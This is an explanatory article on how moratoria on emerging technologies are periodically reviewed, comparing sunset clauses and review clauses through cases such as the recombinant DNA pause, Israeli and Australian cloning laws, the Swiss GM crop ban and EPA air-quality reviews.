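# Periodic scientific review of moratoria on emerging technologies

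## What a moratorium is and what there is to review

A moratorium is a temporary or provisional prohibition of a specified activity. Since the mid-twentieth century, governments, treaty bodies and groups of scientists have adopted moratoria on nuclear tests, commercial whaling, the dumping of radioactive waste at sea, genetically modified crops, human cloning and experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Several of these activities were so new that nobody knew how much harm they might do, and many of the people who stopped them intended to reconsider once they knew more. Periodic scientific review is one way to do so. Experts examine the evidence at intervals, and decision-makers then use their findings to decide whether to keep, change or lift the prohibition.

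The word "moratorium" comes from Roman law, where an emperor could grant a debtor a delay in paying. It is now used much more broadly and rather loosely. *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology* (Herzog and Parson, 2016) gives the most careful definition, which places a moratorium between consent and prohibition. A moratorium may lead to a full ban, free resumption, or resumption under controls. Specifying one means settling its scope (which activities must stop), its actors (who adopts it and whom it binds) and its termination conditions (what must happen for it to end). The actors may be a group of researchers who agree to restrain themselves or a government that restrains them. A termination condition may be a date, an outside event, a finding, a vote, or a mix of these.

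A permanent ban includes no condition for ending it. A legislature can repeal it, but nobody has committed to reconsidering it. Under a licensing rule, the activity continues, and an authority decides case by case who may carry it out. Britain regulates research on human embryos this way.

In politics, "moratorium" sometimes means "a ban I don't want to call a ban", as Cook-Deegan observed in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a 1997 paper for the US National Bioethics Advisory Commission. His example was federal funding for research on human embryos and fetuses. Congress restricted it through spending laws that expire every year, but in his reading it intended a permanent ban. Congress was still renewing the restriction when Herzog and Parson wrote two decades later. An expiry date is therefore poor evidence that a prohibition is temporary, and a prohibition without one may be a true moratorium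 if the people who imposed it have said what would end it.

### Three reasons for stopping

Herzog and Parson compared twelve moratoria, seven from international diplomacy and five from science and technology, to advise on a possible moratorium on climate engineering (deliberate large-scale intervention to cool the planet). They report that no earlier study of moratoria had drawn on more than two cases. They included only moratoria that had come into force, formally or in practice, since roughly 1950, had stirred debate in the United States or internationally, and had already been well described by other scholars. They identified three types among the twelve.

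A risk-management moratorium stops an activity whose dangers may be serious but are not yet well understood, to allow time to assess and control them. A principled-conflict moratorium is a partial victory for people who think the activity is wrong whatever its consequences but lack the votes for a ban. A bargaining moratorium keeps negotiators from making tempting moves, such as drilling in a disputed seabed, that would wreck a deal they all want.

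| Type | Cases that fit cleanly | Cases that fit in part |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Recombinant DNA; research on dangerous viruses | Radioactive dumping; whaling; cloning; genetically modified crops |
| Principled conflict | Fetal research | Radioactive dumping; whaling; cloning; Antarctic mining |
| Bargaining | Antarctic territorial claims; US-Mexican oil and gas deposits; nuclear testing; certain trade complaints over intellectual property | Antarctic mining; genetically modified crops |

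The sample excludes moratoria that were proposed but never adopted, so it cannot show how often calls for a moratorium succeed. Four of the five science cases are largely American. Herzog and Parson also built their types from the same twelve cases they then sorted into them, so the good fit of seven cases is weaker evidence for the types than it seems. They call these ideal types and offer their wider use as a conjecture.

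Still, the sorting explains why some reviews end an argument and others do not. When people disagree about how likely a harm is, evidence can change their minds, and a competent review may settle the matter. A review helps much less when the objection is one of principle. The whaling commission's scientific committee repeatedly reported that hunters could take some species without risking extinction. Opponents who thought whaling wrong in itself then attacked the committee's methods or the enforcement of catch limits, and Herzog and Parson suspect that the strong scientific results may have made the conflict worse. In a bargaining moratorium, the parties mostly know what they want already and need to reach an agreement, which a panel of experts cannot do for them.

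The line between opposing a technology on principle and opposing it because of risk is not sharp. Principled opponents seldom win a moratorium alone and have to recruit allies who worry about risk, and a review can still persuade those allies. Some people who speak only of risk demand more certainty than any assessment could provide, and in practice they behave much like principled opponents.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

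The best-known risk-management moratorium concerned recombinant DNA, the technique of cutting DNA from one organism and splicing it into another, most often a bacterium, which then copies it whenever it divides. Fredrickson, who directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, when it wrote its rules on the subject, recounts the history in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). In 1971 the laboratory of Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned experiments that included putting genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters. Colleagues objected, and Berg shelved that part of the plan.

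Two years later a newly isolated enzyme had made splicing easy. Participants at a conference on nucleic acids voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences for advice, and the Academy turned to Berg. He met with six colleagues for a day in April 1974, and in July the group published a letter asking scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that their strain lacked. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, to plasmids (small rings of DNA that can pass between bacteria) or to other viral DNA. The letter set no end date for the deferral, which would last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to stop the molecules from spreading. To get that work done, the group called for an international meeting early in 1975 and for an NIH committee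 to write safety rules.

As far as anyone knows, everybody complied with the recombinant DNA moratorium. In *The recombinant DNA controversy*, Berg and Singer (1995) recall that compliance was universal, although many researchers doubted the moratorium was needed. Both helped organise the meeting that followed and had reason to remember the episode kindly. But Cook-Deegan, who catalogued infractions, also found no violations from the voluntary phase, and only two of the later federal rules.

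About 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. Working groups had estimated the hazards of experiments with plasmids and bacterial viruses, animal viruses, and DNA from higher organisms, but they had very little data. The animal-virus group had misunderstood its timetable and wrote its draft the night before the meeting opened. The groups mainly ranked experiments by suspected danger and proposed stricter laboratory precautions for the more worrying ones. Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge, England, pressed for the use of bacteria and viruses too weakened to survive outside the laboratory, which made resuming the research much easier to accept.

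On the last morning Brenner proposed a show of hands on the sentence "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over," and nearly everyone supported it. Only four or five people voted against the conference statement as a whole, and the best-known of them thought the restrictions too heavy. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now wanted to lift the moratorium without the detailed rules that the plasmid group had recommended. Joshua Lederberg feared that such recommendations would become law. Andrew Lewis, a young NIH virologist, had instead written a minority report asking for more caution, and the activist group Science for the People had sent an open letter urging scientists to keep the moratorium until the public had a say. The conference never formally discussed that letter.

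The pause ended after about seven months, except for experiments that used DNA from highly dangerous organisms or more than ten litres of culture. A new NIH committee met the next day and adopted the conference statement as interim rules. In 1976 the NIH issued full guidelines, which listed prohibited experiments and set four grades of laboratory security.

The NIH relaxed its guidelines in steps. In June 1977, at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, experts agreed that the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* was harmless and that inserted DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. The revision that followed in December 1978 lowered the required precautions for most experiments, exempted those of least concern, and set a procedure for further changes, according to Talbot's insider's account, *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (1983).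 The NIH then amended the guidelines about every three months. In July 1981 it exempted work with the laboratory strain, which about 80 per cent of all studies used, according to Johnson's briefing for Congress, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (1982). In 1995 Berg and Singer reported that millions of experiments had been done without any documented hazard to public health.

Herzog and Parson count this as a highly effective moratorium, and the evidence supports that. But it was an easy test, because the feared danger turned out to be small and the reviewers' findings matched what the researchers wanted. The episode shows that scientists can pause research, review the risks and loosen the rules as the dangers prove smaller than feared. We don't know whether the same people would have prolonged the pause if the findings had been bad.

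It is also unclear how anyone can learn whether an activity is dangerous while nobody is doing it. Herzog and Parson think this was not much of a problem for recombinant DNA, because the main risk was an escape from the laboratory, and scientists could improve containment without running the forbidden experiments. Fredrickson, however, recalls that the answers would ultimately have to come from the experiments that looked hazardous. Both seem partly right. Improving containment required no risky work and was enough to justify a cautious restart. Learning how dangerous the altered organisms were took longer, and much of the evidence came after work had resumed.

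### Five questions for any review

The signatories of 1974 left much undecided. Five questions help identify the gaps, and they apply to any arrangement for ending a moratorium: when does the review happen, who carries it out, what must the reviewers judge, what happens if nobody acts, and who must respond to the findings?

The 1974 letter gave a rough date for only one meeting. One meeting was enough because containment offered a way to restart research safely. For climate engineering, Herzog and Parson expect each round of experiments to raise new uncertainties, so they recommend a first term of perhaps ten years, with periodic reconsideration after that.

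Most of the reviewers at Asilomar wanted to do the experiments. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025) cites the absence of Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist and campaigner against biological weapons, as one reason to question how representative the gathering was. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier recombinant DNA work at Harvard and MIT for six months, and a very different panel reviewed it. Its members included a nurse, a social worker, an engineer and a former mayor who owned a heating-oil business, and none of them knew anything about the subject beforehand. After more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended letting the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with a few additions. The two groups reached similar conclusions despite their differences, which is some reassurance about the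 Asilomar verdict, though the Cambridge panel had the NIH rules as a model.

The questions put to reviewers can decide the result before they meet. The organisers of Asilomar restricted it to safety and deliberately left out the ethics of altering plants, animals and people, partly for lack of time and partly because such uses seemed remote. This made agreement possible, but it left ethical objections unanswered at the conference.

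A restriction's default is whether it lapses or continues if nobody acts. The 1974 deferral had no end date, so formally it would have continued. But it depended on goodwill, and the NIH later hurried to issue its guidelines, partly for fear that support for the voluntary Asilomar rules would erode.

No law obliged anyone to respond to the Asilomar statement. The NIH chose to respond, and with its 1978 revision it published a document explaining the changes it proposed and why it had rejected others. A later NIH director could have ignored a similar report without breaking any rule set by the 1974 letter or the conference.

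Legislators and treaty negotiators have mostly relied on three designs for revisiting laws and treaties. A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. A review clause requires a review by a set date but leaves the law in force whatever the reviewers conclude. A review conference is a scheduled meeting at which the parties to a treaty examine how it works and may change it.

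All three are open to the drafters of a moratorium that has only been proposed so far, a pause on creating AI systems that are, or might well be, sentient, meaning capable of experiences such as pleasure and suffering. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has argued for one version. Whoever adopts the pause will have to say what evidence, or whose decision, could end it.

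## Sunset clauses: restrictions that expire unless renewed

A sunset clause sets an end date for a restriction in the law itself. Some months before that date, a body named in the law reports on how the science and the public debate have changed. Legislators then renew or amend the restriction. If they do neither, it lapses.

Under a sunset clause, people who want a restriction to continue must win a majority again each time it is due to expire. Renewal also requires the reviewers to report early enough for the government to introduce a bill and for the legislature to find time for it alongside more urgent business.

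### The American cloning proposals

The American debate on human cloning produced a model sunset clause, although Congress never enacted it. In February 1997 scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned by somatic cell nuclear transfer, which moves the nucleus of a body cell into an egg whose own nucleus has been removed. President Bill Clinton stopped federal funding for attempts to clone a person this way and asked the National Bioethics Advisory Commission, a panel of outside advisers, what else to do. In *Recommendations of the Commission* (1997), the members agreed that cloning a child was unsafe for the time being and therefore morally unacceptable. They said other concerns, such as psychological harm to the children and damage to social values, needed more thought. "Time is an ally in this regard," they wrote, because animal experiments would supply data while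 the public debated the issue.

They therefore proposed a federal law against cloning a child that would bind private clinics as well as public laboratories. It would include a sunset clause of three to five years to make sure that Congress looked at the question again. Before the law expired, an oversight body would report on the state of the technique and on the ethical and social issues as the public then understood them. They wanted any state laws to include a sunset clause too.

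Clinton's bill, the Cloning Prohibition Act of 1997, set specific time limits. A White House file, *Cloning [2]*, contains the text alongside rival bills. The ban would have covered nuclear transfers performed "within five years after the date of its enactment", so the government could still have fined somebody in the sixth year for a violation in the fourth. The commission was to report to the President within four and a half years of enactment on the science, the ethical and social issues, and whether to continue the ban. The commission's recommendations had not asked the oversight body for that last judgement. The bill also authorised the commission to continue for five years, so that it would still exist to carry out the review.

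This schedule had weak spots. The report would have gone to the President, although Congress had to vote. Congress would have had as little as six months to read the report, hold hearings and pass a new law, and nobody was required to respond to the report.

A rival bill by Representative Vernon Ehlers had no sunset, but it would have had the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, review the law's effects within five years. As amended by a House committee, the bill barred federal money for research that used nuclear transfer to produce human embryos. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine, which represents fertility specialists, preferred a sunset. Its own draft of January 1998 copied the five-year term and the report at four and a half years from Clinton's bill. An unsigned comparison in the same file lists the sunset among the strengths of Clinton's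 bill, on the grounds that attitudes to artificial insemination, heart transplants and test-tube babies had also changed.

None of these bills became law. Nearly everybody in Congress wanted to outlaw cloning to produce children, but members disagreed about cloning embryos for medical research. Supporters of the research wanted to forbid only the transfer of a cloned embryo into a womb, while opponents wanted to forbid making cloned embryos at all. In 2001 the House of Representatives voted 265 to 162 for the broader ban and rejected the narrower one (Gutman, *The US Congress decided to ban genetic cloning*), but the Senate did not pass the broader ban.

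In *Human Cloning and Human Dignity* (2002), some members of the President's Council on Bioethics proposed a four-year moratorium on cloning embryos for research. During that time, the federal government would review embryo research and related practices and propose a policy. The moratorium would lapse after four years if Congress took no further action. All seventeen members who stated a position wanted a permanent ban on cloning to produce children. They feared that a moratorium on it instead might waste the best chance of getting a ban.

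Only three of the seventeen council members favored a moratorium on research cloning for its own sake. Seven wanted to ban it permanently and seven wanted to permit it under regulation. Most of the moratorium's support therefore came from members who wanted a permanent ban, and the council described it as a partial step in their direction. This is close to a pure case of what Herzog and Parson call a principled-conflict moratorium. Four years of animal research might have shown whether cloned embryos were medically useful, but not whether it was right to create and destroy them. The members who wanted to proceed also doubted that waiting would produce the evidence, arguing that only experiments with human cells could show what the research was worth.

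Congress adopted neither the moratorium nor the regulated alternative. Cloning to produce children remained legal under federal law, although every member of the council wanted to ban it.

California reviewed its moratorium on human cloning and legislated again before it expired. The state adopted the five-year moratorium in October 1997, with fines of up to $1 million for companies, and the law was due to expire on 1 January 2003. In a January 2002 report, a state advisory committee favoured a permanent ban on cloning to produce children. The legislature enacted one later that year.

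### Israel's cloning law

Israel has kept the sunset clause and renewed its law five times. Members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, introduced three bills in March 1997 (Ben-Or, 2000, *The Israeli Approach to Cloning and Embryonic Research*). The Knesset passed the resulting law unanimously on 29 December 1998 (BioWorld), for a term of five years. The *Prohibition of Genetic Intervention (Human Cloning and Genetic Manipulation of Reproductive Cells)* (Knesset, 1999) forbids human cloning and creating a person from eggs or sperm with deliberate, permanent genetic changes. Offenders face four years in prison or a fine.

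The law assigns the review to the Supreme Helsinki Committee, a standing body that already vetted certain medical experiments on people. By 1 March each year, the committee reports to the health minister and the Knesset's science committee on scientific, ethical and legal developments. It also advises the minister on the prohibitions. On its recommendation, the minister may permit particular kinds of genetic alteration, but not cloning.

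| Version | Published | Term ended | Time without a law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original law | 7 January 1999 | January 2004 | Almost three months |
| First renewal | 31 March 2004 | 2009, probably May | About five months |
| Second renewal | 22 October 2009 | May 2016 | A few days at most |
| Third renewal | 25 May 2016 | 23 May 2020 | Between two and ten weeks |
| Fourth renewal | July 2020 | 29 May 2024 | Apparently none |
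| Fifth renewal | May 2024 | 31 May 2029, according to the government's bill | |

Cloning a human being was legal in Israel during the gaps between the law's expiry and its renewal. The Knesset's science committee took up the first renewal on 12 November 2003, less than two months before the law ran out (*Protocol No. 30*, 2003). It debated the bill again the following March, after the law had lapsed (*Protocol No. 62*, 2004). Hayadan's *Ban on cloning for five years* (2004) reported that the committee had meanwhile voted to make the law permanent, against the advice of the government and experts, and that the science minister moved to restore a five-year term.

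The second renewal came even later. The committee was still discussing the bill on 10 September 2009, according to its *Protocol No. 13* (2009). The committee's chairman, Meir Sheetrit, said of the government, "They are asleep on the job," The Jerusalem Post reported. He pointed out that anyone who had tried to clone a person during the gap would have gone unpunished, though there is no sign that anybody tried.

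The 2020 gap is harder to measure because Israel's Basic Law on the Knesset extends laws that expire soon after a general election until three months into the new parliament's term. This probably kept the ban in force until mid-June, and the Knesset renewed it in July.

The advisory committee started earlier before the next expiry, recommending another term in March 2023, fourteen months ahead. Its director told the Knesset Science and Technology Committee in July 2024 that the advisers meet a year in advance so that the Knesset has time to act (*Protocol No. 38*, 2024). She did not expect anyone to start cloning during a lapse, but thought it improper to let one happen. The Knesset passed the renewal in May 2024, the month the old term ended. The six months in Clinton's bill look short by comparison.

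The Knesset could have avoided the gaps by making the ban permanent, but it has repeatedly chosen not to. In 2009 scientists persuaded the science committee that a permanent law would frighten researchers away from all cloning work, even work unrelated to reproduction, for fear that they might later have to abandon it. In the notes to the *Prohibition of Genetic Intervention Bill, Amendment No. 5* (2024), the government gave a different reason, that a technique not yet known might appear within four or five years and prove suitable for treatment or research. The government also praised the temporary ban for forcing the Knesset to actively decide at intervals.

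The Knesset has used the renewals to change the law as well as extend it. The *Prohibition of Genetic Intervention (Amendment) Law* (2004) defined human cloning by one method, the transfer of a nucleus. In 2016 the Knesset replaced this with a ban on any technology that could clone a person, by a vote of 31 to 2, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Knesset passes law against human cloning for next 4 years*. In 2024 it extended the rule on genetic changes from eggs and sperm to other cells, because researchers were learning to grow tissues and organs from many cell types and might one day create a person without eggs or sperm. If the law had been permanent, someone would have had to notice each gap and find parliamentary time to close it.

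The annual reports have worked less well. The science committee did not discuss the report for 2021, because that Knesset never formed the committee. The law now requires the committee to discuss the reports. When it heard the report for 2022 and 2023, the acting chairman was the only member listed as present.

That meeting nevertheless revealed a problem. Researchers at the Weizmann Institute had grown a model of an early human embryo from reprogrammed cells, without egg or sperm, and had not sought the Supreme Helsinki Committee's approval. After discussing the experiment with the researchers, the committee's chairman said it had been lawful. The science committee's legal adviser thought that the wider wording adopted in May now forbade such work, and the chairman agreed, although both said that nobody had meant to stop the research. They thought the minister's power to issue permits, which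 nobody had yet used, might offer a solution.

### Switzerland's moratorium on genetically modified crops

On 27 November 2005, 55.7 per cent of Swiss voters approved a popular initiative that barred farmers for five years from growing genetically modified plants or keeping genetically modified animals. The ban did not cover research, so scientists could still apply to run field trials and learn about the crops while commercial growing was prohibited.

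Within weeks the government commissioned research to be done during the moratorium. The Swiss National Science Foundation ran the resulting programme, National Research Programme 59, with 12 million francs. It funded about thirty projects on the benefits and risks of releasing genetically modified plants, covering soil, insects, gene flow to wild relatives, farm economics, law and public opinion. In June 2008 masked activists attacked a trial of modified wheat in Zurich, and researchers spent heavily on guards and fences.

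The programme could not finish within the five years. In 2010 Parliament extended the moratorium to November 2013, stating that it wanted to wait for the results, which came in August 2012. The researchers found no harm to human health or the environment that they could attribute to genetic modification as such. They also found that the crops then available offered Swiss farmers only modest economic gains, and that modified and conventional crops could coexist if farmers kept them apart.

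These findings did not justify a longer ban on safety grounds, but Parliament extended it to the end of 2017 as part of a package of farm legislation. Supporters now argued that consumers did not want the products, that farmers saw little use for them, and that a reputation for farming without genetic modification helped to sell Swiss food. The programme's doubts about the economic benefits suited their case. The programme had been the reason to prolong the moratorium while the research was under way, but its safety findings did not determine whether the moratorium continued.

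In 2017 Parliament extended the moratorium to the end of 2021 and rejected the government's proposed rules for growing modified crops beside conventional ones after that date. In 2021 Parliament extended it again, to the end of 2025, this time mainly because of genome editing. The technique can change a plant's DNA without adding genes from another species, which had raised the question of whether the old rules should apply. Parliament told the government to draft rules for such plants by the middle of 2024, and the government put its draft out for consultation in April 2025. That year Parliament moved the end date to 31 December 2030 to leave time to settle the new law.

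Switzerland has never let its moratorium on genetically modified crops lapse by accident, and it has given a public reason for each extension. But a measure adopted for five years will have lasted twenty-five. This shows that experts can answer the question they were given without settling the one legislators vote on, since a majority may reasonably dislike a crop that experts consider safe. It doesn't prove that the review failed. Several Australian states have put end dates on their moratoria on these crops.

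### One-year sunsets in spending laws

A budget rider, a condition that the US Congress attaches to a government funding law, is a one-year sunset clause. It lapses with the law unless Congress includes it in the next one. The best-known rider on embryo research, the Dickey-Wicker amendment, dates from January 1996. It bars the federal health department from funding the creation of human embryos for research, or research that destroys embryos or knowingly exposes them to more than a set level of risk. Cook-Deegan thought such riders were intended as permanent bans.

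Congress has renewed the amendment every year. No law requires a report before the vote, and the amendment is a few lines in a bill that keeps the government open, so the yearly deadline gives members little reason to examine it. Stopgap spending laws usually extend the same conditions.

Renewing the amendment repeatedly without debate still had a legal effect, because it helped to fix the meaning of the text. In 1999 the health department's lawyers concluded that the amendment did not forbid research on stem cells that somebody else had already taken from an embryo. Opponents later challenged this reading in court, and a judge briefly halted the funding in 2010. In 2011 a federal appeals court ruled for the government, partly because Congress had re-enacted the same words year after year while knowing how the department read them.

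A second rider, from December 2015, prevents the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for clinical trials involving embryos with heritable genetic changes. In 2019 a House subcommittee left it out of its draft bill, but the full committee restored it within weeks, after a short public debate. The annual deadline made that debate possible but did not provide members with new evidence.

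### Studies of state sunset laws

American states have the longest experience with sunset clauses, though mostly for government agencies and licensing boards. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, after a campaign by Common Cause, a citizens' group that wanted more accountable government. Under such laws, an agency closes on a set date unless the legislature reviews and renews it.

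Thirty-six states had adopted sunset laws by the early 1980s. When the political scientist Richard Kearney surveyed the states in 1990, about a dozen had repealed or suspended them. Reviews took a great deal of legislators' and staff time and attracted lobbyists for the professions under review, though some officials credited them with better-run agencies and closer oversight. Kearney's survey can show what officials thought of the reviews and how many states repealed or suspended the laws, but not what would have happened without the reviews.

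Researchers have tended to use statistics to test whether sunsets reduce regulation. In 2012 the economists Russell Sobel and John Dove compared the review procedures of all fifty states and found sunset requirements among the features associated with less regulation. Their publisher, the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, favours free markets and generally argues for fewer rules. The comparison also does not easily separate cause from effect, because states whose voters dislike regulation may be more likely to adopt sunsets. Less regulation is a poor measure of a review's quality, because a good review ought to keep the restrictions that are still needed.

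Texas has one of the most thorough sunset review systems. Since 1977 a commission of legislators and members of the public, with its own professional staff, has reviewed about 130 agencies on a cycle of roughly twelve years. By the commission's own count, the legislature has abolished some forty agencies and merged others. The commission has an interest in showing results, but its count of abolished agencies is easy to check.

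A sunset deadline can become a bargaining chip. In 2017 the renewal of the Texas Medical Board, which licenses the state's doctors, became caught up in a fight between the two chambers of the legislature over property taxes and transgender people's use of public toilets. The regular session ended without a renewal, and the governor had to call a special session to prevent the board from expiring.

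## Scheduled expert reviews: restrictions that stay in force while a committee reports

A review clause requires someone to examine a law by a set date, but the law stays in force whatever the examiners conclude. Because the law doesn't expire, it can't lapse by accident, as Israel's cloning ban did, and nobody can threaten to let it run out as a way to win something else.

The clause also moves the burden of winning a vote from the people who want to keep a restriction to the people who want to change it. If the legislature ignores the report, the restriction continues. The clause requires only a report, perhaps with public consultation and a list of recommendations. Unless the drafters add further requirements, nobody has to debate the report, respond to it or order another.

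### Australia's cloning and embryo laws

In December 2002 the Australian Parliament passed two linked Acts. The Prohibition of Human Cloning Act outlawed cloning for research as well as for reproduction. The Research Involving Human Embryos Act let licensed scientists use embryos left over from fertility treatment.

The embryo Act (Australian Government, 2002) had both a sunset clause and a review clause. The sunset clause applied to a rule that limited researchers to embryos that already existed on 5 April 2002. Legislators had worried that clinics would make surplus embryos to supply laboratories. The rule lapsed on 5 April 2005, before anyone had reviewed it, and the minister did not appoint the reviewers until June. The lapse did no apparent harm. The reviewers found no evidence of overproduction, and a licensing system was by then working, so they saw no need to bring the rule back.

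The review clauses required one independent committee to review both Acts and report within three years, by 19 December 2005. It had to consider advances in fertility treatment and medical research, as well as "community standards", and recommend any amendments. The report went to both houses of Parliament and to the council of national and state leaders.

John Lockhart, a retired Federal Court judge, chaired the committee. The Australian Parliament's *The Lockhart Review Recommendations* profiles its other five members: a haematologist who specialised in ethics, a neurologist, a neuroscientist, a professor of law and Barry Marshall, the microbiologist who shared that year's Nobel Prize in medicine. None of them represented a religious body. In six months the committee gathered evidence from every state and territory and received 1,035 written submissions. On the last permitted day, it delivered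 a unanimous report with 54 recommendations.

Nearly everyone who gave evidence wanted cloning a child to remain a crime, but opinions divided over cloning embryos for research. The Legislation Review Committee (2005) reasoned that the greater an activity's potential benefits, the stronger and more widely shared the ethical objections had to be to justify forbidding it. Wide disagreement therefore weakened the case for making an activity a crime. The committee recommended letting scientists clone embryos under licence, as long as nobody put them in a womb or grew them for more than 14 days. It also wanted to let researchers use animal eggs for this, to reduce the number of eggs they needed from women.

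The committee's rule rests on a moral view about what the criminal law is for, which stem cell research cannot establish. Someone who believes that an embryo has a right to life has no reason to accept that other people's disagreement weakens that right. The committee conceded that it often had trouble telling moral arguments from scientific ones, and it expected the disagreement to continue. *Regulating stem cell research and human cloning in an Australian context* (2008) criticizes the committee for mostly considering how the research should proceed and hardly reconsidering whether it should. The article also reports that even opponents of the research thought the consultation was wide-ranging.

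The review was useful for improving the law's wording. The 2002 definition of an embryo began so early in fertilisation that it had, apparently by accident, stopped fertility clinics from studying how to mature eggs in the laboratory and store them frozen. The committee proposed a definition that started at the first cell division.

Prime Minister John Howard rejected the report and said the laws needed no change. Although the review clause required nothing further, members of Parliament drafted their own bills, a Senate committee held another inquiry, and the parties allowed a free vote. The Senate passed the amendments by 34 votes to 32, so one switched vote would have produced a tie and defeated the bill.

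The amending Act became law on 12 December 2006, almost a year after the Lockhart report, and allowed research cloning under licence. Its long title names the Lockhart recommendations as its basis (Australian Government, 2006). The original bill also allowed the use of animal eggs, according to a comparison by the Australian Parliament, but legislators removed that provision.

The amending Act required one more review, to report before 12 December 2010. The minister appointed the committee on 21 December 2010, nine days after its report was due, and it reported on 27 May 2011. The restrictions stayed in force throughout, so people outside the process had little reason to notice the delay.

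Peter Heerey, another retired Federal Court judge, chaired the five-member committee, which included the law professor from the Lockhart committee, an immunologist, a midwifery academic and a Catholic priest. The public sent 264 submissions. The Legislation Review Committee's *Report of the Independent Review of the Prohibition of Human Cloning* (2011) made 33 recommendations, and the members split over several of them. A majority wanted to keep licensed research cloning, even though it had achieved little and scientists had learned in 2007 to turn ordinary body cells into cells much like those from embryos. They asked the licensing body to take the lack of progress into account when considering new applications.

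The committee also concluded that the review clause probably required no further review after theirs. They thought this was a mistake in a field changing so fast, and asked for a review every five years. By October 2016, the date of the Australian Government (2016) compilation of the embryo Act, Parliament had neither added this requirement nor amended any of the sections of the Act that the committee wanted changed. The prohibitions remained in force, but the obligation to review them had ended. One reason Parliament made no changes is that most of the 33 recommendations were technical or advised leaving things alone.

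### Air-quality standards in the United States

The US Clean Air Act has one of the longest-running review clauses anywhere, though it applies to pollution limits rather than a moratorium. The Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set limits on six common air pollutants, including soot, ozone and lead, and those limits stay in force until the agency changes them. Health standards must protect the public with an adequate margin of safety, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that the EPA may not consider cost when setting them. The EPA must review the science and the standards at least every five years and revise the standards as appropriate, as the environmental lawyer Walke (2025) told a congressional committee.

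In 1977 Congress created a standing body, the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee (CASAC), to advise on these reviews. By law, its seven members must include a physician, a member of the National Academy of Sciences and someone from a state air pollution agency. For large reviews, the EPA has usually added a panel of specialists.

A review begins when EPA scientists collect the new studies and judge how strongly they link a pollutant to each kind of harm. Staff then estimate how much illness and death would remain under the current limit and under stricter ones. They also write a policy assessment, which sets out the options the evidence could support. CASAC criticises drafts in public meetings and sends the EPA administrator written advice on whether to change the standard. The administrator proposes a decision, takes public comments and issues a final rule, which opponents can challenge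 in a federal appeals court.

The Act also requires the EPA to explain any important difference between the administrator's proposal and the committee's advice. In 2006 CASAC recommended lowering the annual limit for fine soot from 15 micrograms per cubic metre to 13 or 14, but the administrator kept it at 15. In 2009, ruling on a lawsuit, the appeals court sent the decision back because the EPA had not adequately explained how that limit protected health. The agency lowered it to 12 in 2012.

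The EPA has often missed the five-year deadline. It completed reviews of the soot standards in 1987, 1997, 2006, 2012 and 2020, and never finished one within five years of the last. Lead is the worst case. The agency set a limit in 1978 and did not revise it until 2008, when it cut the limit to a tenth after environmental groups had sued. The Act lets citizens sue the agency over a missed deadline, and a judge can then impose a timetable. Lawsuits have determined much of the schedule. The 1997 soot decision, for example, resulted from a federal court order.

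Letting a restriction continue by default is cautious only if the restriction is strict enough. The lead standard stayed in force while the EPA delayed, but children were breathing air under a limit ten times as high as the one the agency eventually thought safe.

Presidents' appointees have also repeatedly changed who gives the advice. In October 2018 the EPA disbanded the specialist panel for the soot review. CASAC, chaired by the risk analyst Tony Cox, went ahead without it, and most of its members advised keeping the 12-microgram limit. The EPA kept it in December 2020. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, had meanwhile hosted a meeting of members of the disbanded panel, who called for a stricter standard.

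In 2021 President Biden's EPA administrator, Michael Regan, dismissed all the members of CASAC and appointed seven, including two from the old committee, according to The Hill's *EPA announces new clean air advisors after firing Trump appointees*. The new members agreed in 2022 that the annual limit was too weak, and most favoured one between 8 and 10. The EPA set it at 9 in 2024.

Much of the evidence was the same for both verdicts, though some new studies had appeared in between. The members differed mainly over what would count as proof. Cox doubted that studies comparing death rates in dirtier and cleaner places could show that soot caused the deaths. Most specialists think that many such studies, together with laboratory work, can show this. A committee's verdict on a question like this depends heavily on who chose the members.

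On 28 January 2025, days after President Trump returned to office, every member learned by email that the EPA was "resetting" the committee, Michigan Public (2025) reported. The EPA said this would reverse the politicisation of its advisory bodies under Biden. The seats stayed empty for more than a year. In March 2026 the agency named Cox chairman again and appointed six others (*Administrator Zeldin Announces Selection of Members to the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee*, 2026). Two work for state regulators, one for a steelmaker and one for a producer of carbon black. The other two are a Colorado eye doctor and a statistician.

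None of them is an academic researcher, though academics have usually made up most of the panel, as Reilly and Guillén (2026) pointed out in *Zeldin skips over academics for influential EPA advisory panel*. Supporters saw an improvement in the change. The National Association of Scholars' *NAS Welcomes EPA Appointments to the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee* called Cox and the statistician, Stanley Young, eminent figures and acknowledged the association's ties to both.

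The new committee held its first public meeting in July 2026, almost eighteen months after the dismissals, while reviews of the lead, ozone and nitrogen oxide standards were under way. Former advisers had set up an unofficial committee to do the same work, according to E&E News' *Dismissed EPA science advisers reconvene under nonprofits*. Its advice may be good, but the administrator has no duty to explain a departure from it. This may be why the official seats are contested. Mondaq's *EPA Again Reconstitutes the SAB and CASAC* suggests that membership became a "political football" because judges give so much weight to the official committee's recommendations.

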